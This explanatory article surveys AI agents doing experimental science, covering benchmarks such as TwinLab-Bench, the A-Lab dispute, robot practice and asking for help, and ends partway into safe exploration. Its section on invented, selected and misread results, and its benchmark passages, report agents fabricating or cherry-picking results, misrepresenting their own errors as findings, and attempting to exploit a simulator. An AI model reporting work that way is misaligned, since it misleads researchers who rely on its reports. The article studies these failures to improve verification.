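Co-Scientist generated 272 possible recipes. The researchers chose some of the highest-ranked ones and improved them over 25 rounds of experiments, producing a layered crystal that looked much like the intended MXene. They haven't confirmed its atomic structure, and the process still yields little material and leaves it badly oxidised. Wang told China Science Daily that the work was not a fully closed loop because people were still very important to it.

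At first, only 11.5% of attempts to reproduce the crystal succeeded. The researchers found that the main problem was oxygen leaking into the furnace, not the recipe. After they cleaned the quartz tube, replaced the seals and improved their maintenance, the success rate rose to 68%.

An undetected fault like this can lead an agent to a wrong conclusion. Suppose an agent rejects any recipe that fails three times in a row. It would reject this recipe 69% of the time (0.885³) with the leaking furnace, but only 3% of the time (0.32³) with the repaired one. An agent can guard against this by regularly repeating a recipe known to work. If that recipe starts to fail too, the equipment is probably at fault.

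### What sets the pace?

Faster thinking helps most when experiments are short. Suppose a laboratory has 60 days and can start a new round only after analysing the previous one:

| Time for each experiment | Rounds if planning takes a day | Rounds if planning takes an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 57 | 720 |
| 4 days | 12 | 14 |

For experiments as slow as Adam's, almost eliminating the planning time allows only two more rounds. The laboratory can instead run many experiments at once, as Adam did, but experiments in the same batch can't benefit from one another's results, so a system that needs one result to choose the next experiment still has to wait.

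Equipment problems can also interrupt experiments. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots mix powders, bake them and test the resulting materials day and night. A jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty container can halt the work. The system then alerts a graduate student, who can look through the lab's cameras and try to fix the problem from bed. Some instruments weren't designed for robots, so the team once attached a fake finger to a machine to press its start button.

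Better organisation can save a lot of time with the same equipment. *Autonomous closed loop optimization for MAX phase synthesis* (2026) describes a system for making a family of layered ceramics. Closing the loop increased the number of recipes the laboratory could test from 8 to 24 a week and produced about three times as many clean batches over eight cycles.

Checking the results takes longer as the number of experiments grows. The A-Lab, which works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, had to correct a 2023 paper after outside scientists questioned its claims of new materials. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 600 scientists that found a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for ways to verify AI's output.

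The delay is greatest in medicine. Zitnik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. KIRA6 and ripasudil have produced promising results in cells, but an agent cannot learn from those cells whether either drug will help patients. Finding out will take further laboratory work and clinical trials, however quickly the agent can suggest the next compound.

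## How well do agents design experiments and interpret the results?

Even with a fully automated laboratory, an agent can run the wrong experiment or misinterpret the results. Research may require three different abilities. The first is carrying out an analysis that someone else has specified, such as calculating a yield from an instrument's signal. The second is choosing the next measurement from a list, as Bayesian optimisation does when it picks a temperature. The third is designing an experiment from scratch, which means deciding what to compare, which controls to include and which result would show that the agent's idea is wrong.

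Most tests of AI scientists cover only analysis and choosing experiments from a list, as Wan and Zhu point out in *TwinLab-Bench* (2026). A test can store the result of every experiment on a list, but an agent that designs its own may propose one that nobody has run.

### An agent that plays the laboratory

Wan and Zhu's benchmark has 52 tasks, nearly all adapted directly from the records of real laboratories, such as open notebooks, raw instrument files and published datasets. For each task, Wan and Zhu chose a point in the record when an important question was still open. The agent gets what the laboratory had at that point. The answer, which comes from later evidence such as a notebook entry, a correction or a new analysis of the data, is hidden from the agent.

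A run has five steps:

1. The agent reads the notebooks, data and draft conclusions.
2. It describes an experiment in ordinary language, including the materials, the settings and the number of repeats.
3. A second agent plays the laboratory. If the real laboratory ran that experiment, the second agent looks up the result. If not, it runs a program that Wan and Zhu wrote from the laboratory's data, which can estimate results for similar conditions.
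4. The experiment uses up part of a budget, counted in units such as laboratory days. Scarce samples are gone once the agent has used them. The agent can then design another experiment.
5. The agent submits a report, and a third agent scores it against the hidden answer.

The budget is usually one to three times what a known solution needs, so an agent can follow up a few wrong ideas but can't try everything. In some tasks, the correct answer is that the budget is too small to settle the question.

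A report must reach the right conclusion and support it with evidence from the agent's own experiments. If it falls short on any of a few core points, it scores zero. These are the average scores of some of the 13 models:

| Model | Physical sciences | Life sciences | Engineering | All tasks | Cost of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34.0 | 48.0 | 58.3 | 45.0 | $424 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.6 | 44.5 | 47.6 | 40.2 | $141 |
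| GPT-6.1 Sol | 28.5 | 29.2 | 41.3 | 31.7 | $46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32.0 | 33.2 | 24.2 | 30.7 | $309 |
| DeepSeek-flash | 14.0 | 24.1 | 23.3 | 20.0 | $12 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 18.2 | 14.9 | 23.4 | 18.1 | $83 |

Fable 5.2's average of 45 probably means that it solved about half of the tasks, because reports that pass seem to score close to 100 and the others score zero. Small differences between models may be due to chance, since most models attempted each task only once. DeepSeek-flash attempted the whole benchmark three times and averaged 15.9, 21.4 and 21.9.

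Wan and Zhu also replayed an expert solution, taken from the record, in each simulated laboratory. These solutions averaged 97.8, which shows that an agent can solve the tasks within their budgets. But whoever put the solutions together already knew the answers, so a scientist seeing the problems for the first time would probably score lower. The study did not test scientists in this way, so we don't know how much lower.

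### Explanations that the agent never tested

Opus 5.5 scored zero on 16 of the 33 tasks that require experiments. Its most common mistake was to accept an explanation without running an experiment that could have ruled out the alternatives, which it did in seven of the 16. In four others, it settled on a procedure after an early comparison that had too few samples or a confounder. In one, it used up a scarce material before finding out how best to use it. In the remaining four, it misread its results or reported them wrongly.

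In one task, a test for glycogen, a stored sugar, in oyster tissue gives readings that are about 30% too low. Opus 5.5 checked the pipettes with water and concluded that they worked. It then measured the samples again and blamed the calibration, which converts the instrument's signal into an amount of sugar. It never tested the step that caused the error, a one-microlitre sample transfer that delivers only about 70% of that volume.

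Measuring again could not have told the two explanations apart, because both predict another low reading. One experiment that could is to dilute the sample tenfold and transfer ten microlitres, which should contain the same amount of sugar. If the true value is 100 and the larger transfer is accurate, the two explanations predict these readings:

| Experiment | If the calibration is wrong | If the small transfer is at fault |
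|---|---|---|
| Repeat the measurement | 70 | 70 |
| Dilute tenfold and transfer ten microlitres | 70 | 100 |

If the agent thinks the explanations are equally likely, the dilution has an expected information gain of one bit. Repeating the measurement has an expected gain of zero and protects only against random error.

Opus 5.5 often knew what to do. Wan and Zhu had it write a plan before each run, then compared the plan with the decisions that mattered for the score. It earned 87% of the available credit on decisions it had stated in full and 62% on those it had not mentioned. It lost credit on 11 decisions that it had planned correctly. In nine of these, it ran the planned experiment but then drew the wrong conclusion or wrote a faulty report. For example, when looking for patients whose cells use oxygen abnormally, it regrew one patient's cells twice, got low results both times, and still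 called the cells normal.

A larger budget would have helped only a little. Of the 21 failed runs in which experiments counted against a budget, only eight used at least 90% of it. When Wan and Zhu doubled the budget for those eight, two passed. Opus 5.5 used almost its whole budget in 63% of its successful runs but only 24% of its failed ones, so it often stopped with a wrong answer when it had enough budget left to check it.

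### How realistic is the simulated laboratory?

Even a good agent could fail if the laboratory's readings were wrong. In 831 runs, 76% of the readings came from the real records or from programs fitted to the same laboratory's data. To test the programs, Wan and Zhu hid some recorded measurements on three tasks and had the programs rebuilt without them. The rebuilt programs' median error was 0.74% for conditions between known ones and 2.47% for conditions outside the known range.

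The records are public, so a model might also remember an answer from its training. Wan and Zhu therefore changed the true cause of the problem in 11 cases while leaving the agent's documents unchanged. In one case, the agent ran no experiment that the change affected. In eight of the other ten, its conclusion matched the new cause, which it could not have remembered.

The agent that simulates the laboratory knows the hidden answer and could reveal it. An audit of 7,808 replies found only one such leak that the judge had missed, and that run still scored zero. When Wan and Zhu told Opus 5.5 that it could exploit weaknesses in the simulation, all nine of its attempts failed.

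The benchmark leaves out much of laboratory work. Agents describe their experiments in words and never handle a sample, so they don't have to notice a physical fault such as the foam at Genentech. Wan and Zhu also built the tasks with help from Opus 5.5, one of the models they tested. This may have made the tasks easier or harder for that model than for the others.

### Worlds with rules that someone wrote

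Other benchmarks use entirely simulated systems, which makes it easier to isolate one skill. *BoxingGym*, from 2025, has ten statistical models from fields such as psychology and ecology. Because the rules are known, researchers can calculate the expected information gain of each experiment and compare the agent's choice with better ones. The agent must also explain its findings to another AI model, which then tries to predict new results. An agent can therefore choose experiments well but explain its findings badly, or the reverse.

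*NewtonBench*, also from 2025, tests whether agents can discover physical laws. Its 324 tasks cover 12 areas of physics and use altered laws, so an agent can't just recall a textbook. For example, gravity might weaken with the cube of distance instead of the square. The agent chooses the conditions, observes what happens and proposes a formula. Giving stronger models a tool for running code sometimes made them do worse, because they began fitting formulas before they had explored enough. Opus 5.5 made a similar mistake when it stopped early in TwinLab-Bench.

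*DiscoveryWorld*, from 2024, covers more of the research process. An agent moves around a virtual world, picks up objects, uses instruments and works out, for example, how to date an object from its radioactivity. The benchmark has 120 tasks and scores finding the right explanation separately from completing the assignment, since an agent may complete the assignment by luck.

The original papers tested models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best agents can do now. The benchmarks are still useful for finding which skill an agent lacks. But they include only the rules that their designers wrote, so they leave out problems the designers didn't think of, such as a drop of oyster tissue that doesn't fully leave the pipette.

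### Does a good score carry over to a new task?

A laboratory that wants to use an agent has to choose a model, whether to use one agent or several, and which documents they can search. Testing the options on familiar tasks helps only if the best ones also work well on new tasks. In *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize*, Johnson and Abshire (2026) studied this problem at the microscope maker Carl Zeiss. They tried 105 versions of an agent that controls an X-ray microscope, with 53 tests and 1,949 runs in total.

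They then trained a statistical model to predict which runs would succeed. Its score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen successful run above a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.78 for new versions of the agent on familiar tests, but only 0.55 on new tests. Its predictions mostly reflected which tests were easy. For instance, almost every version could move the microscope's stage, but most failed at long procedures.

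The agents could still do new tasks. In successful runs on separate tasks, the agent centred a 3D-printed plastic block, measured it, chose the imaging settings, scanned it and found holes inside. Counting the holes was the least reliable step, because the agent wrote new code for it each time. Fixed programs handled the movements and geometry, which went wrong less often. The ranking of different set-ups did not carry over to the new tasks, so a laboratory should test an agent on the tasks it needs done before relying on it.

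### Research work at Epoch AI

Many research tasks have no single hidden answer, so Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tests models on tasks from its own staff's work. It grades the results by hand, using the standard it applies to employees. In a first round in October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026).

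Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected every piece of that work or sent it back for revision, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that a model can do 65% of the job. The models could suggest promising research directions but had more trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it well enough on the first attempt.

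In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports November results of 82% for Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a problem for any system in which an agent judges its own experiments.

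Other tests show how much the result depends on the task and on the people used for comparison. In *InnovationEval*, another Epoch project, agents tried to invent a way of training AI models as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents had never seen that method. Their best attempts produced only 15% of its improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing, as Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*

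Agents did much better in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train faults such as deception and flattery out of models. They searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes, measured the result on public benchmarks and tried again. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers and also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used. Starting from human ideas did not improve the agents' results.

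The comparison was easier for the agents than the one in *InnovationEval*, because each researcher had at most eight hours, while the published method in *InnovationEval* came from a full research project. The agents also got a clear score after each experiment, unlike a scientist trying to explain a strange reading.

Choosing what to study may be harder for agents than designing the study. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. Hall and Myers also mention a broader analysis in which AI has overtaken a human expert baseline at directing its own research, so this weakness may depend on the field or on how researchers measure it.

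### The A-Lab's new materials

The dispute over the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, shows that software can misread the result of an experiment that robots carried out well. In November 2023, Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted, in 17 days. Computer calculations had predicted that the compounds would be stable. Software proposed the recipes, partly by learning from published ones.

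The A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. Atoms in a crystal form a regular pattern that scatters X-rays strongly at certain angles, producing peaks that help identify the material. Nobody had made the target materials before, so there were no measured peaks for them. The software therefore compared each powder's peaks with those calculated from the target's predicted structure. It then adjusted the details of that structure to improve the match, a procedure called Rietveld refinement, and estimated how much of the powder was the target compound.

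In a 2024 paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues examined the A-Lab's products one by one and concluded that it had not discovered any new materials. Many of the automatic fits were poor, and they judged that software could not yet do this kind of analysis reliably. They also found that about two-thirds of the supposed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds.

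Suppose a predicted crystal contains two metals, A and B, in alternating positions, while a disordered version has them in the same positions at random. Both versions can have the same main peaks, but the alternating pattern should usually add some weak ones. If these are missing, the powder is probably the disordered material. Software that checks only how well the main peaks match will report success in either case.

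This is the same kind of mistake as blaming the calibration for the low oyster readings, because the evidence fits the preferred explanation and an alternative equally well. The weak peaks can distinguish the two explanations, but they may be too faint to see if A and B scatter X-rays similarly. In that case, the laboratory needs another kind of measurement, or should report that the result is inconclusive.

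Ceder accepted that a person could analyse the data better than the A-Lab's software had, but he defended the overall achievement and said the aim had been to show what a laboratory could do without people. The team later corrected the paper and changed "novel materials" in its title to "inorganic materials".

The A-Lab did show that robots could choose recipes, make powders and measure them around the clock. The critics disputed the claim that had attracted the most attention, that the products were new. Ceder's group has since used LLM agents in a laboratory that searches for materials that conduct lithium. One TwinLab-Bench task uses data from that laboratory. The tested agent has to check the automatic analysis against the raw measurements before deciding which of the earlier agents' ideas to drop.

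### Can prediction replace experiments?

The models in *SciPredict* could not predict results reliably enough to make running the experiments unnecessary. They were right about 20% of the time and could not tell which of their predictions to trust. Human experts were no more accurate overall but were much better at judging which results they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the results they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable.

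Value of information shows why this matters. Suppose a prediction is right with probability p, and acting on a wrong one costs C times as much as running the experiment. Skipping the experiment is worthwhile only if

(1 − p) × C < 1.

At 80% accuracy, skipping the experiment makes sense if a mistake would cost less than five times as much as the experiment. At 20%, it makes sense only if a mistake would cost less than 1.25 times as much, which isn't the case for most experiments that anyone would want to run.

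Wan and Zhu later tested prediction because they needed to know whether a language model could simulate a laboratory by itself. They asked DeepSeek-flash for the results of experiments whose real results they already had. When the model had only a description of the task, 41% of its answers fell outside the margin they allowed, and its answer changed substantially 31% of the time when they repeated a request. When it had the laboratory's raw files, 14% of its answers were wrong. When it also had the programs fitted to the laboratory's data, 2% were wrong.

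Prediction can work well for conditions close to ones the same laboratory has already measured, but it works much less well for finding out what is wrong in a laboratory from general knowledge. Without data or tools, Opus 5.5 found the right answer on only two of the 52 tasks. It and DeepSeek-flash also failed all 33 tasks they attempted with a budget of zero, but this is weaker evidence because the scoring requires results from an agent's own experiments.

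Predictions are more useful for deciding which experiments to run first. Making a prediction also makes the result more informative, because a surprising reading may reveal a fault in the equipment or in the agent's understanding. This only works if the agent takes the surprise seriously instead of finding a reason to dismiss it.

### Invented, selected and misread results

An agent's report can be false because the agent never ran the experiment, left out results that didn't fit, or misunderstood a real result. Each of these problems needs a different check.

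Comparing an agent's report with the computer's logs can expose invented results. Google's Co-Scientist produced far fewer invented results with this check and other safeguards. But in a laboratory where people write down the readings by hand, there may be no log to check.

Selective reporting is harder to detect because every reported number may be real. If an agent tests 20 useless changes to a program and reports only the one that looks significant by chance, a reader will have no reason to doubt the result. Detecting this requires a log of every experiment and someone to compare the full log with the report.

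An agent can log an experiment completely and honestly and still misinterpret the results. In Epoch's October test, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to finish their work, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, although its own text limit had caused them.

Wan and Zhu's results suggest that mistakes like this are common. They classified 126 runs from all the models they tested. In 43 runs the agent's report was correct, in 69 it was plausible but wrong, in six it was incomplete, and in eight the agent never submitted one. Wan and Zhu deliberately included many failed runs, so these figures don't give the error rate of a typical agent. But when agents failed, they usually submitted a convincing report with a wrong answer.

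A reviewer who sees only the finished paper can easily miss such errors. In *InnovationEval*, Owen and Bye warn that AI will claim to have automated AI research when it hasn't. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that an automatic reviewer's score cannot be trusted by itself, and uses reviewers who also examine the files behind each paper. It also finds that computing power is not the bottleneck, which fits TwinLab-Bench, where doubling the budget made few of the failed runs succeed.

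## How do robots gather information by acting?

An agent in software or a laboratory gets its readings from programs and instruments that people have set up. A robot can also move its own sensors, so it can choose what to look at, push or lift.

### Looking behind things and pushing them

In 1988 the computer scientist Ruzena Bajcsy argued that a machine should control its sensors to get better information, instead of only analysing the images it receives. She called this active perception. If a cereal box hides part of a table, a robot can't tell from the picture whether there is a cup behind the box, but it can move its camera and look. In *Revisiting Active Perception*, Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos (2016) suggest that weak computers and expensive hardware may have held such methods back, and expect modern computing to revive them.

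In interactive perception, the robot also changes the scene. *Interactive Perception* (Bohg, Hausman and colleagues, 2016) describes two benefits. Touching things produces signals that would not otherwise exist, such as a box's resistance to a push. The robot also knows what it did, which helps it interpret the signal. If a box slides two centimetres, the robot can infer little about its weight without knowing how hard it pushed.

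Suppose a robot has to pick up a closed box and thinks there is a 60% chance that it is full. It gives the box a gentle push, which moves an empty box 90% of the time and a full one 20% of the time. If the box stays where it is, the chance that it is full rises to

0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 92%.

If the box slides, the chance falls to 0.12 / 0.48 = 25%.

Whether the push is worthwhile depends on how the robot will use the result. Suppose lifting with two arms always works but carries a penalty of 2 for the extra time. Lifting with one arm has no penalty if the box is empty, but a penalty of 10 if it is full, because the robot will drop it. Two arms are better at first, and still better if the box slides once, because one arm then has an expected penalty of 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. A single push therefore has no value, because it can't change the decision, and a robot that looked only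 one step ahead would never push. But if the box slides twice, the chance that it is full falls to 7%, and the expected penalty for one arm falls to 0.7. Planning two pushes reduces the expected penalty by 0.46, before subtracting any penalty for the pushes themselves.

The calculation treats the pushes as independent. If a ridge in the table is blocking the box, even an empty box will not move on any push, so the robot should try something else, such as lifting a corner.

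### Curiosity as a reward

A robot without a task can still learn how its surroundings behave. One way to encourage this is to have a model predict what the robot's sensors will show after each action, and to make the robot's reward the size of the prediction error. As the model improves, the reward for familiar things shrinks, so the robot moves on to things it can't yet predict.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), agents rewarded only for curiosity learned to play many Atari games. Games suit this method because their designers tend to show new things to players who make progress.

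A curious agent can get stuck watching pure noise. If a television shows random pictures, the agent will never learn to predict them, so it can keep earning rewards by watching. When researchers put a television like this in a maze, the agents learned much more slowly, although some eventually learned to reach the goal.

*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a simpler world, a grid in which every visit to one half shows the agent 200 random bits. The best prediction for each bit is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the total error can't stay below about √200 × 0.5 = 7.07, however long the agent trains. In the other half, the error falls as the model learns, so an agent rewarded for prediction error ends up getting the most reward from the noise. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) notes that watching noise adds no value of information, even though the prediction error stays high.

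One remedy is to reward the agent for reducing its prediction error, instead of for the error itself. This reduction is called learning progress. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work. If opening drawers lowers the error from 8 to 5, the agent gets a reward of 3. If the error is still 7.07 after an hour of watching noise, the agent gets no reward.

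Another remedy is to train several models and reward the agent for finding things on which their predictions differ. Christiano and colleagues used a similar method to choose video clips for people to compare. Models trained on enough noise will all predict the same average, but their predictions of what is in an unopened drawer may still differ. With either remedy, the agent has to spend some time on the noise before it can tell that there is nothing to learn from it.

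### Robots that practise

Many general-purpose robots now run on a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and an instruction such as "fold the shirt" into movements. The model usually learns first by imitating people who steer robots by remote control. These demonstrations take a lot of people's time, and they may not show how to recover from the model's own mistakes.

Google DeepMind's *AutoRT* (2024) was an early effort to have robots collect varied data with less supervision. One model described what a robot could see, and a language model proposed tasks for it. More than 20 robots in several buildings recorded 77,000 attempts at these tasks, some under remote control and some on their own.

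Later projects also used robots' attempts to improve the model that controls them. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe a method developed at the company Physical Intelligence:

1. The robot attempts a task. A person records whether it succeeded, and may take over to correct a mistake.
2. A second model learns from all the attempts so far to predict how many steps remain until success. It gives attempts that are likely to fail a very bad score.
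3. Software uses these predictions to judge each movement. If the prediction falls from 400 steps to 300 while the robot takes only 50, the robot is 50 steps ahead of expectations. The software labels movements "positive" if they gain enough and "negative" otherwise. It always labels human corrections "positive".
4. The VLA trains on good and bad movements together with their labels. At work, it gets the label "positive" as part of its instructions, so it produces movements like those that earned the label.

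Two rounds of 300 attempts, with no human corrections, let the robots fold 50% more T-shirts and shorts per hour. In a harder test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position in which it often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. The robots assembled fewer boxes per hour after the first round of practice, but after the second they assembled twice as many as they had originally.

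Amin and colleagues say the robots explored mainly through random variation in their movements and through human corrections. The robots did not use curiosity rewards. Exploring this way works only if the model already does roughly the right thing.

A robot can also focus its practice on the few seconds of a task that cause most of the trouble. In *RL Token* (2026), also from Physical Intelligence, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues left the large model unchanged and trained a small network to adjust its movements during those seconds, such as when pushing an Ethernet plug into its port. With the original model alone, the robot often touched the port, backed away and tried again. After practice, it pushed the plug in with one smooth movement, and if the plug caught, it kept pressing and wiggled the plug. None of the human demonstrations showed this wiggle, so the robot had learned it from practice,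 not from its training data. Half of its insertions were faster than the fastest demonstration.

Robots can also improve without new trials by making better use of old data. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model for eight tasks, including restocking shelves and making tea, on a fleet of 16 robots. On the four longest tasks, a model that only imitated people scored 0.68, with partial credit for completing some of the steps. Training on existing records, including failures, raised the score to 0.79, and four hours of practice raised it to 0.91. About half of the gain therefore came from existing records.

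The largest of these projects, *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), had 96 robots practise packing a phone and its accessories into a box. People had corrected the robots during earlier training but now only recorded the outcomes, reset the tables and watched for danger. After each failure, software took up to three seconds of the recording from just before the end and looked for similar moments in successful attempts by any of the robots. The model then trained more often on what the successful robots did at those moments.

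The model succeeded 79.2% of the time before practice. After practice with 16 robots, it succeeded 86.7% of the time with this search and 64.2% without it, when it simply imitated its own successes. With only eight robots, it got worse even with the search, perhaps because there were too few successes to cover the different ways it failed. Each robot practised for the same time whatever the size of the fleet, so the experiment can't show whether 16 robots would have done as well as 96 if they had practised six times as long.

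Something broke down about every 22 minutes, but the other robots kept working, so the fleet lost only 1.3% of its time to faults. The researchers estimate that the fleet would have collected only a third as much data if all the robots had waited for the slowest one after each attempt.

| Project | Task | Practice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amin and colleagues | Assembling boxes | 1,920 attempts, some with corrections | Twice as many boxes per hour |
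| Xu and colleagues | Driving in a screw | Between 15 minutes and 5 hours per task | Success rose from 20% to 65% |
| Wang and colleagues | Eight tasks with one model | About 60 robot-hours | Average score rose from 0.88 to 0.95 |
| *Learning from Fleet Experience* | Packing a phone | About 660 robot-hours | Success rose from 79.2% to 98.3% |

The tasks differ too much for the table to show which method learns fastest. But the last result is impressive, because the researchers tested the model on two robots that were not used for practice, and people steering robots by remote control succeeded only 75% of the time.

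All four projects still needed people to judge attempts and reset the scene. In *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026), a robot picks tasks that are possible with the objects in front of it but that it hasn't mastered, then grades its own attempts. Its success rate on eight tasks rose from 55% to 71.9%. People measured these rates independently, which matters because a robot that grades itself too generously could appear to improve when it hasn't. *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used models trained on videos of people to suggest how a robot could have rescued a failed attempt. Learning from these suggestions raised the success rate on seven tasks from 40% to 81%.

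Robots may also come to need less practice on each task. In April 2026, Physical Intelligence released π0.7, a more general model that can operate an espresso machine about as well as models trained specifically for it.

### Asking for help with a guarantee

Practice doesn't help a robot with an ambiguous instruction. If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls, one plastic and one metal, the robot should probably ask which one. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built a system called KnowNo that decides when to ask. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold based on past cases:

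1. People collect 400 past cases and mark the correct action in each. An LLM suggests four possible actions for each case, the software adds "something else", and the LLM gives each option a probability.
2. The software ranks the 400 cases by the probability that the LLM gave to the correct action.
3. People choose a target, such as 85%. Since 85% of 401 is 340.85, the threshold is the 341st highest probability in the ranking. Suppose this is 0.12.
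4. In a new case, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.12. If exactly one remains, it carries out that action. Otherwise it asks.

Suppose the LLM gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.55, the metal bowl 0.30, and the other three options 0.08, 0.04 and 0.03. Only the two bowls pass the threshold, so the robot asks which one to use. If the plastic bowl were the only bowl there and scored 0.91, no other option could pass, and the robot would use it without asking.

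The method guarantees that

P(the correct action is among those kept) ≥ 85%.

If the new case comes from the same source as the 400 old ones, its correct action is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The action passes if it ranks in the first 341, and the chance of that is 341 / 401, or just over 85%. An unlucky set of past cases could still give a poor threshold, so Ren and colleagues made theirs slightly stricter so that the guarantee holds for 99% of possible sets of past cases.

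The LLM's probabilities don't need to be accurate, because if they are poor, the threshold falls, more actions pass, and the robot asks for help more often. In one set of kitchen tasks, KnowNo asked for help 67% of the time with Google's PaLM 2 model and 86% of the time with GPT-3.5, but it chose the right plan about equally often with both.

For tasks with several steps, the software ranks each past case by the lowest probability that the LLM gave to a correct action at any step, so that the guarantee covers the whole plan. Ren and colleagues tested this with a real robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. The robot's plans were right 76% of the time, compared with 41% when it couldn't ask. But it asked at 58% of the steps, and at least once in 92% of the trials. A simpler method that was equally accurate asked at 72% of the steps.

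The guarantee depends on new cases resembling the past ones. If the past cases come from an office kitchen and the robot moves to a hospital, its success rate could be much lower than the target. The guarantee also assumes that people answer correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen action. In the kitchen tests, 87% of the plans were right, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks.

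KnowNo's confidence threshold is fixed, so it is the same whether a mistake would start a fire or put an apple in the wrong bin.

The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the assumption that new cases resemble past ones is less plausible when a robot acts in several steps. Each action affects what the robot sees next, so one unusual choice can lead to situations unlike any of the past cases.

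Other later work tries to reduce the number of questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the LLM so that fewer steps need human help, then sets the threshold in the usual way. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), the model first lists what the person might mean and how likely each meaning is, then judges which actions fit each one. This makes the model less overconfident about things the robot can't do and reduces how often the robot asks for help.

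### Practising in simulation

Practice in simulation can take less time and human work than practice with real robots. The 660 robot-hours of phone packing took 96 robots most of a working day. A thousand simulated robots running at normal speed would need 40 minutes for the same amount of practice, and nobody would have to reset a table or repair a broken arm. Software can also check exactly whether a simulated screw is in place, so nobody has to judge each attempt.

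A simulator includes only the physics its designers put in. Small errors in friction or flexibility may not matter when a robot moves a block across a table, but they can ruin a task that depends on precise contact. A robot could learn to wiggle an Ethernet plug in simulation only if the simulator accurately modelled how the plug and port bend under pressure. A robot may also learn to exploit a mistake in the simulator, and that skill won't help it in the real world.

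Some methods transfer well from simulation to real robots. *PhysVLA* (2026) describes a system developed in simulation that corrects a VLA's movements. Without retraining, the system raised a real arm's success at putting a sponge on a plate from 9 of 20 attempts to 19. But a sponge is soft and a plate is a big target, so this is only weak evidence of how well the system would handle tasks that require great precision.

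Kyle Vedder argues in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that robots should learn as LLMs do, first by large-scale imitation and then by reinforcement learning. For robots, the second stage would take place in simulations built from real scenes. Le Fil Robotique's *Passage à l'échelle de l'apprentissage par renforcement VLA sim-vers-réel* (2026) reports on a method that instead generates the scenes with AI, to replace expensive real data.

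A robot could combine the two kinds of practice by learning in simulation to cope with many different rooms and objects, then spending a few hours on real hardware learning the movements that depend on exact contact. The results of Xu and colleagues suggest that a few hours of hardware practice can be enough, at least when the robot already performs the rest of the task well.

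## Can an agent explore safely when some mistakes cannot be undone?

A robot that drops a phone while practising can pick it up and try again, but it can't recover from driving off a cliff, and a software agent can't recover the only copy of a file it has deleted. Safe exploration means learning by trial while avoiding unacceptable outcomes during the learning itself, so an agent that hits someone while learning to drive has failed even if it ends up driving perfectly.

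*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) notes that every learning agent must sometimes take actions it doesn't understand well. A video game limits the harm to a lost score, but other settings have no such limit, and programmers can't list every possible failure in advance. The paper adds that better exploration may be more dangerous. An agent that moves at random will probably wander near the top of a staircase, while one that follows a consistent plan to find out what is at the bottom will go over the edge.

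### The two-door argument

Suppose an agent faces two unmarked doors. One leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 a day, and the other leads to a room that gives nothing. If the agent can leave a room, it can switch the next day if it chose badly. It will collect at least 999 over 1,000 days, so the mistake hardly matters. Most mathematical guarantees for learning agents similarly show that the agent's average shortfall compared with a good strategy, which learning theorists call regret, shrinks towards zero.

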